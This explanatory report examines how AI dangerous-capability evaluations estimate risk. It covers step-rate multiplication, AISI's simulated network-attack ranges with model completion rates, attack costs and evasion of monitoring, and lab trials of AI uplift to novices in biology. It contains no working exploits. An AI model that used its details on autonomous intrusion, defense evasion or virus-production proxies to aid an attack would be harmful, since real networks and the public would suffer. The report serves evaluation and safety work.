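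The one task that went wrong under the strict rule shows how much the estimate can depend on the starting point. The model rarely passed the first milestone, and when it did, its work was poor. Starting the second milestone from this work gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%, about forty times higher. In the full runs, the model succeeded once in 100 attempts, which is too few successes to measure the true rate well.

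Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite this analysis as a reason to doubt the transport assumption. The tendency to underestimate is the more worrying result for a safety decision, because developers would use milestones mainly to argue that a dangerous outcome is very unlikely.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Some researchers go further and use benchmark scores to estimate the success rates of steps that nobody has tested. SaferAI, a research organization that works on AI risk management, has done most of this work. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) begins with a single step, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware against a large company. It sets the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. Cybersecurity experts then looked at five puzzles of increasing difficulty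 from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance of success with a model that could solve it but nothing harder. Their estimates implied a 30–35% chance with the models then available, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Only seven experts finished, and the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the question. The other five had worked in two separate groups, whose final estimates for the fourth puzzle were 55–60% and 33%. The more cautious group argued that the puzzles are isolated challenges, while real malware development involves many connected problems. The groups therefore disagreed about how far success rates on isolated steps carry over to real operations, and more puzzle results wouldn't have settled that.

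*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI report, applied the approach to complete attacks by modeling nine attack scenarios. In each model, the expected yearly damage depends on the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of success at each step of the attack. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts, made them for all nine. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

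The researchers did ask for the right kind of step rate. Each expert estimated the chance of passing a step given success at the previous one and a particular benchmark score, but this is hard to estimate well. In the example with easy and hard targets, the correct answers are 80%, 85%, 89%, 93% and 95%. An expert who pictures a typical target each time, and forgets that the hard ones have mostly dropped out, will answer 80% five times and arrive at 33% for the whole workflow instead of 54%. The two benchmarks also cover only technical skills, yet the researchers used them for steps that involve persuasion, such as tricking an employee, because no suitable benchmark existed.

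Caban (2026) also uses multiplication, but to estimate the quality of the tests themselves. *Measurement Without Validity* argues that an evaluation can lose validity when developers generate the tasks, when they simulate the users, and when software judges the results. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, Caban's method gives an upper limit of 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% on what remains. Caban presents this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and could not measure the third loss for any of the paper's five benchmark setups. The true upper limit can also be higher. If validity means the share of test items that each stage leaves sound, the Fréchet bounds allow anything from 25% to 70%, with 70% remaining if the items spoiled at the second and third stages were all already spoiled at the first.

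### Splitting an event into too many conditions

A long list of conditions can make almost anything look improbable. Ten conditions at 90% each multiply to 35%, and 20 multiply to 12%. The arithmetic is correct, but people tend to set the individual probabilities too low and leave out other ways for the event to happen. Forecasters sometimes call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Suppose security records show that a criminal group gets into 80% of the companies it targets. An analyst who ignores the records might split the break-in into five steps: the group finds an employee's address, writes a convincing email, gets the employee to open it, gets the employee to type a password, and finds that the password works. Giving each step a cautious 90% yields 59% for the whole break-in. This estimate is too low partly because few people will say 99% when they can imagine something going wrong, and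 these small reservations multiply. Also, a group that has found the right employee and written a convincing email is probably competent, so its chances at the later steps should be higher. And if the email fails, the group can send another or look for an unpatched server.

Murray and colleagues discuss this trade-off in their methodology. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, and they show defenders where an attack is weakest. But an estimate built from steps misses routes that an expert judging the whole event would have allowed for without listing. Experts may also have different attacks in mind, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. The researchers therefore avoid splitting a step if good data exist for its overall result. They also leave out steps that would help an attacker but aren't necessary, and avoid counting the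 same cause of failure twice. Their calculations still have no term for routes nobody thought of, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

This bias is especially easy to miss in an argument that a model is safe. A developer who lists 12 things that would all have to go right for an attacker appears thorough, and every addition to the list lowers the estimate. An evaluator can check for the bias by also estimating the probability of the whole event directly. If the two estimates are far apart, the evaluator should look for a missing route or a step whose success rate wasn't conditioned on success at the earlier steps, rather than simply trust the more detailed calculation.

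### When multiplication is defensible

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps is most useful when testers can run the whole workflow but it almost never succeeds. If a system completes a task once in 400 attempts on average, there is a 78% chance that 100 full runs will all fail. If the task consists of two steps that each succeed once in 20 attempts, testers can learn much more by spending half their effort on each step. Statisticians call this method multilevel splitting and have long used it to estimate the probability of rare events.

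Multiplying the success rates of two steps gives a sound estimate if the second step is tested from situations the system reached by passing the first. Testers save these situations and restart from a random sample of them. The sample keeps the errors the system made and the easy targets it tended to succeed on, so the second rate is a conditional step rate. If the system has never passed the first step, testers have to prepare a starting point themselves, and the estimate again depends on the transport assumption.

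The estimate also requires every milestone to be necessary and the order to be fixed. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of the DeepMind tasks, comes close because the model has to download the software, create a wallet and generate an address, and there seems to be no other way to do it. Few intrusions have such a fixed route. Where routes differ, testers can still divide a run at points that every route must pass through, such as gaining control of the main server, though there will be fewer of them. Testers should also report how many tries the estimate allows and the consequences of a failure.

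When only isolated step rates are available, their product describes only one possible scenario, so an evaluator should report it with the Fréchet bounds and the likely effect of retries. An evaluator who claims that a system can't complete the workflow needs a figure that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. The product is a poor choice for this because differences between targets, retries and other routes can all push the true rate above it. The lowest step rate, adjusted for retries and other routes, is safer, and it's low only if the system is bad at a step it can't avoid. For a claim that the system can complete the workflow, one full run is better evidence than any product.

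## Running the whole workflow: simulated network attacks

Evaluators can run a whole network intrusion on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone.

AISI started with separate puzzles, then built simulated networks, called ranges, because the puzzles left out much of an intruder's work. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that most puzzles run on a single operating system, involve a few machines that can all reach one another, and rarely contain false leads. An intruder in a company's network has to explore, back out of dead ends, and use what they find on one machine to get into another. Ranges that test this are scarce, partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks.

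### AISI's first two ranges

The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, involves about 20 machines in four subnetworks, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The model's goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected database. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in from outside.

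The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the equipment that runs a plant's machinery. An attacker has to get through office-style computers before reaching the industrial ones.

Besides completions, AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Neither model finished Cooling Tower.

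AISI reported that the newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May, also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favor nearly one time in five. The first completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

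By July, finishing The Last Ones was no longer unusual. AISI and CAISI (2026), as the NIST center was then called, jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps and finished six and seven times out of ten.

### From 22 steps to a completion rate

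In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and it completed all 32 in three out of ten attempts. If the average meant a 69% chance of success at each step, the model would complete all 32 only about once in 160,000 attempts (0.6875^32).

The 69% is too low because it counts steps the model never tried as failures. Ten attempts at 32 steps make 320 possible steps, and the model passed 220 of them. If it took the steps in order and stopped at the first one it couldn't do, each of the seven unfinished attempts contains exactly one failure. The other 93 missing steps came after those failures. The conditional step rate c is therefore:

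c = 220 / (220 + 7) = 96.9%

Raising this to the 32nd power gives about 37%, close to the observed 30%. This isn't an independent prediction, because the seven failures in the formula come from the completion count. But the average and the completion count are consistent with a roughly 3% chance of getting stuck at every step, much as in Ord's constant-hazard model.

The same calculation works for the July results, assuming that the 28.5 average covers the 20 attempts by the two leading US models.

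| | Steps passed | Unfinished attempts | Conditional step rate | Calculated completion rate | Observed completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 170 | 9 | 95.0% | 19% | 10% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 220 | 7 | 96.9% | 37% | 30% |
| Two leading US models | 570 | 7 | 98.8% | 68% | 65% |

The conditional step rates differ by less than four percentage points, yet the leading models finish more than six times as often as Kimi K3. Over a long workflow, a small improvement in reliability at each step can make occasional success routine.

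These calculations depend on several assumptions. Rounding matters least, because a true average anywhere from 21.5 to 22.5 steps would put Mythos Preview's calculated rate between 36% and 38%. The assumption that models attempt the steps in strict order is more doubtful. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps fall into nine milestones, which testers use to score progress. If a model reaches a milestone by a shortcut and gets credit for the steps it skipped, the count of steps it attempted is wrong.

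The token limit may also have ended some attempts while the model was still making progress. If that happened in three of Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts, the model failed a step in only four. Its conditional rate would then be 98.2%, and it would finish about 56% of the time with no token limit.

The calculation also treats all steps as equally hard, and the published averages can't show whether they are. The three completed attempts account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven stopped after about 18 steps on average. The averages would be the same if every attempt got through the first 17 or 18 steps, only three got past the next one, and those three then completed the rest. In that case, a new model that could do the one hard step might finish almost every time. If each step instead carried a 3% risk of failure, the same improvement would hardly help. Evaluators could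 distinguish these cases by publishing the step at which each attempt stopped.

The 97% conditional rate is well above the model's 73% on expert-level puzzles. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each of those puzzles, so a tight budget is unlikely to explain the gap. More likely, most steps in The Last Ones are easier than an expert puzzle, which would also explain why 0.73^32 was such a poor estimate of the completion rate. To find out whether working in sequence makes the model worse at a given step, testers would have to test it on each of the range's 32 steps separately.

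### Completion and partial credit

Mythos Preview's first result on Cooling Tower shows how a completion score can mislead. The model never finished the range because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that came before the industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the result therefore did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. When the newer checkpoint finished the range a month later, it was impossible to tell from the completion count whether the model had improved at the industrial steps or only at reaching them.

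Testers could measure that skill directly by starting a model at the first industrial step. This would give an isolated step rate, but it would not show whether the model could reach that step unaided.

An average number of steps, by contrast, doesn't show whether any attempt succeeded. If all ten attempts had stopped after step 22, the average would match Mythos Preview's, but no attempt would have reached the data. An average also doesn't explain why a model stopped. GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going.

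Partial progress can still be dangerous. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model used the progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money. Ranges usually start each attempt from a fresh copy of the network, so two half-finished attacks count as two failures, even though together they might have succeeded on a real network that nobody had cleaned up after the first attack.

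Developers also count completions differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has 15 internal ranges and marks each one as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a model that finishes a range in 10% of attempts would pass it 81% of the time, and one that finishes in 30% of attempts would almost always pass. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who can retry freely, but it greatly overstates the danger from one who will be locked out after a single failure.

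Publishing both the number of completions and the average progress avoids much of this trouble. AISI published only the number of completions for the newer Mythos checkpoint on Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI had to leave the result out of its index of cyber capability.

### The same models on puzzles and on ranges

Across models, puzzle scores and range results tend to rise together. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's scores on expert-level puzzles as 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. At that point, only GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the puzzles but did not complete more attacks, finishing the range in 2 of 10 attempts in AISI's first report and 3 of 10 in a later one.

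Puzzles and ranges can also lead to different estimates of how soon a dangerous capability in closed models will reach models that anyone can download and modify, which governments want to know. On separate tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to leading closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer ranges than puzzles. Governments should probably plan around the shorter gap, since being ready too early does less harm than being ready too late.

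*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, provides the clearest comparison. It describes the company's tests of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, like AISI's ranges, require a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from setbacks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks: network attacks | 94% | 100% |
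| Separate tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Separate tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored close to the maximum on two kinds of separate task, so its successor, Astra, could improve on them only slightly. On whole scenarios, Astra's success rate was more than double Sol's. The results on those separate tasks alone would therefore badly understate the difference between the models. But the scenario score doesn't show that Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection.

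### What an attempt costs

Because Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit, a determined attacker might get further by spending more.

A full 100-million-token run would cost little for a criminal group. AISI put the cost at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another downloadable model. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times. Repeated attempts wouldn't help if DeepSeek always got stuck at the same step, but they could make up for poor reliability if it occasionally got past that step. An evaluator who wants to rule out a successful attack therefore has to test at a budget that a real attacker wouldn't exceed, and allow for repeated attempts.

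### A network with better defenses

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and its designers included a weak path for an attacker to find. In April, AISI promised harder ranges.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest of these, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not plant a route into the network, and its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches individual machines for attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had "expected this range to hold for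 a lot longer."

The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50.

A perfect score on 12 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% on that network. GPT-6 Astra's score counts only "runs that finished". Leaving out a run because a server crashed is fair, but leaving one out because the model was taking too long would remove a failure from the score.

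Zero Energy was also easier than its designers intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. These flaws mean that the range didn't properly test the outer defenses, but the result is still relevant because real networks also have mistakes and missing updates.

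OpenAI's published evidence for Astra's rating covered exploits but not the other condition of its Critical threshold, a complete novel attack on a hardened target. The Zero Energy runs come much closer to testing that condition, and Constantin reports that AISI thinks they support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models.

The strength of this support depends on what "hardened" means. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. On Irregular's test against real software and hardware, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges but none in the hardest category. The two findings are compatible because even if a company follows good security practice and no single product on its network is easy to break, there can still be a weakness in how its systems fit together.

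### What follows for real companies

Sceptics had good reasons to doubt the alarm over Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, they argued that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that many of these comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. On The Last Ones, the early version and GPT-5.5 both averaged around 22 steps, according to The Decoder.

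The absence of a catastrophe was weak evidence about what the models could do, because people who could attack may choose not to, and developers restrict access to their strongest models. It was better evidence about the harm the models were causing at the time. As late as September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

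That has since changed. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap downloadable models. This fits AISI's original conclusion that models could attack small, poorly defended company systems. But it doesn't show that models are carrying out whole attacks on their own, since people may be choosing the targets and doing some of the steps.

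After Zero Energy, AISI can reasonably go further and claim that at least two models can take over a small network with good automated defenses, once they have access to it and with their safeguards switched off. Extending this claim to large companies is harder. Zorz notes that Zero Energy had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that accumulates in most organizations. Some of these differences would help an attacker and others would hinder one, so the range doesn't give even a rough success rate for a typical company. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) makes a broader claim, describing AI progress as changing the risk for all organizations. The warning is sensible because companies need time to prepare, but results from one simulated network can't establish that claim.

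The largest remaining gap is the lack of human defenders. Zero Energy had no security team to investigate an alarm and cut off the attacker. Ghanem called the ability to avoid monitoring probably the first thing to check in an evaluation of this kind. Astra's middling score on Irregular's detection tasks suggests that this ability could matter a great deal, and so does a simple calculation. Suppose defenders had a 5% chance of catching and removing an attacker at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. An attacker would avoid being caught across all 32 steps only 19% of the time, and a completion rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. A model that knew defenders were watching might work more quietly and do better, or it might become so cautious that it ran out of tokens. The existing ranges can't show which, because none of them gave a model a reason to hide from a person.

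## When a person carries out the steps: trials of AI help in biology

Models attacked AISI's simulated networks by themselves, but laboratory biology needs a person to grow the cells, measure the liquids and notice when something looks wrong. Evaluators therefore have to test what people achieve with a model's help. So far, the results have depended heavily on whether those people were solving problems on a computer or doing experiments.

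### Written questions and computer-based tasks

In early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on written troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. Each question is an atomic task in which an expert has already described the problem in the right technical terms. A novice whose cell culture is dying may not know which details to mention and may not recognize a wrong answer.

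Newer benchmarks are designed to be closer to real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced one with 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images chosen for scientific papers may not show the ambiguity of everyday results. But this benchmark still tests the model without a person.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

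The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds of a right answer are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. The success rate is therefore about 3.5 times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 33% and assisted novices 25%, while models working alone scored 49%. Models alone beat assisted novices on most of the tests, so the novices often made the results worse.

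AI access didn't help on one long virology design task, where novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave the novices the key scientific paper, so those without AI didn't need help finding it. They also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. If the supplied paper explains the result, AI helped on other tasks partly by finding information, and it would help less when someone already had the right paper.

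### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of AI help in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with their safety filters off. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

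Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols or technical help. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together they served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged each sample as a pass or fail without knowing which group it came from.

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Internet group (76 people) |
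|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. The P value for the comparison between groups on this outcome was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time.

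The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including two of the three core ones, yet slightly fewer of its members completed all three core tasks. As in the earlier example of two systems with the same step scores, the result depends on whether the same people succeeded at each task. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also finished the cloning, compared with four of 14 in the AI group. These numbers are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

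Multiplying the task scores would have given the wrong answer here too. If success at cloning were unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. Five people in one group and four in the other did, probably because some people were better or more persistent at laboratory work.

The main outcome, completing all three tasks, was closer to passing three separate tests than to carrying out a project from start to finish. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, but the researchers supplied the DNA for virus production, so a mistake in cloning couldn't spoil the virus. The researchers also supplied the laboratory. In a real project, people would have to get equipment and fit the stages together, though they could also take longer than eight weeks.

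### Counting finer steps

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group had higher completion rates at 16 of 17 finer steps. The paper divides the tasks differently and reports higher rates at 21 of 22 steps. In both, the only exception is the last step of cloning.

If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would lead at 16 or more of the 17 steps in about one trial in 7,000. But the steps within a task are not independent, because everyone who reached the fifth step had also passed the first four. If a few more people in the AI group start a task, the group can keep its lead at every later step without further help from the models.

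The count also depends on where researchers divide one step from the next. The AI group was ahead at an intermediate step in virus production, but ten people in each group passed a stricter intermediate threshold.

Hong and colleagues allowed for the nesting by comparing how far each person got in each task. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. After seeing the results, they also combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.6. AI therefore probably helped, but modestly.

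### How large an effect the trial could have found

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. There were only nine completions in total, so the trial had much less power than planned.

Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant. That is 17% of the AI group, or about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. A trial would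 need roughly 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate.

The trial was still large enough to detect a very strong effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend designing uplift studies around the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold increase as an example. If AI had raised the completion rate fivefold, to 33%, about 25 people in the AI group would have finished, and the trial would almost certainly have detected the increase.

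Vaccaro and colleagues also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. In this trial, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data rule out a fivefold increase for these novices, models and tasks, but not a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help counts as dangerous, which company thresholds describe with words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" rather than a number.

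### Why AI made so little difference

The AI group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts, which suggests the models were useful at some point in the work, even if they did not help people finish.

Low success rates could have hidden a modest benefit, a problem known as a floor effect. If most novices are far from finishing, help that gets them from the second step to the fourth doesn't change the number who finish. Cell culture was the only core task that many people completed, and the AI group had its clearest lead there. Among the 64 people in each group who attended nearly every session, 51 with AI and 40 without it succeeded (P = 0.025). The researchers did not adjust this result for the number of comparisons they made, so the P value overstates the strength of the evidence.

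The eight-week limit could have affected the comparison in either direction. With more time, the AI group's faster progress might have led to more completions. But the internet group might also have caught up, in which case the deadline exaggerated the benefit of AI in cell culture.

Many participants also used the models poorly. Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, but this is weak evidence about whether better use would have helped, since people who are struggling may ask more questions.

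In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reexamined the cloning task and report that many people in the AI group had plans that could not have worked. The original analysis counted 56 people in that group as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory work. Many of the 56, however, had requested wrong materials along with the right ones. According to their notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41%, succeeded.

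The recorded step was requesting the right materials, but the task also required people to use them. Choosing materials is computer work, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

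Even so, better cloning advice alone could not have produced many more full completions. Only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production, so at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed at cloning. Most plausibly, the models gave modest help, but difficult tasks and some bad advice kept it from showing up in the completion count.

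### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 77 included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
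|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual completion rates, and the virologists were furthest off, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without AI. But the virologists' median forecasts imply a smaller proportional benefit from AI than the superforecasters' do, so the virologists were arguably closer on uplift.

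After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which AI raised completion from 5% to 25%, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success therefore only about doubled their original estimate of the risk.

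### A smaller trial, and the case for repeating the large one

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. They had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, a task that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in favor of the o1 group would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

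The paper reports that after a second attempt the totals were four of five with AI and three of five without. However, it describes only one additional success in the internet group, which would make two of five. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should focus on describing how people succeed or fail, because laboratory trials will rarely be large enough for formal statistical tests. Detailed records are valuable, as the later discovery about Active Site's cloning task shows. But a description of ten people can't rule out much, whereas Active Site's trial ruled out a very large effect.

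The Los Alamos researchers also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, which would increase statistical power. If nobody in Active Site's internet group had finished, five completions in the AI group would have been enough for a significant result, instead of 13. But if a task is that hard, everyone in both groups may fail. To get useful data even then, the researchers suggest letting people attempt each stage whether or not they passed the one before, though this would give only success rates for isolated steps.

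A METR researcher who helped run Active Site's trial argues that such trials should take place about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Companies often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new leading models came out during the trial. The researcher considers it tolerable for trial results to arrive after a model's release if the developer can respond to a worrying result by tightening the model's safeguards, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

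The trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of large biology benchmarks, and the researcher considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than funding. Developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to develop.

No repeat of the trial with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Forecasters who knew the 2025 results expected 7% of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat. That forecast now looks low because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held participants back. If the forecast were right, a trial of the same size would have almost no chance of detecting a difference between the two groups.

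### Novices or experts

Critics of novice trials argue that the trials study the wrong people. Someone with training knows what to ask, can spot a bad answer and may need help with only one difficult step. A model could therefore become dangerous when used by experts well before it could guide a beginner, and a policy triggered only by novices' success would come too late. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with science degrees, and the FBI concluded that an American biodefense researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

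The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a biological attack if able to. A country of 50 million adults would have 50 such people, while its 50,000 trained biologists would include only 0.05 on average. Novices would then account for more of the danger unless experts were over 1,000 times as likely to succeed, which they might be for a project as hard as making a biological weapon. The calculation also assumes that willingness to attack is unrelated to training, and nobody knows whether that is true.

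OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns people with basic technical training, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team that lacks a rare specialist. Active Site's trial provides evidence about the first threshold but almost none about the second. Even for the first, the evidence is limited because most participants were undergraduates working for hourly pay and a bonus, and a determined attacker might work harder. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. The trial gives some reason to doubt this for beginners, but it did not test people with that motivation.

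AI may also help experts less at the laboratory bench than at the computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. The report covers ordinary research, however, and a team stuck on one design problem might need only the kind of help that AI already gives well.

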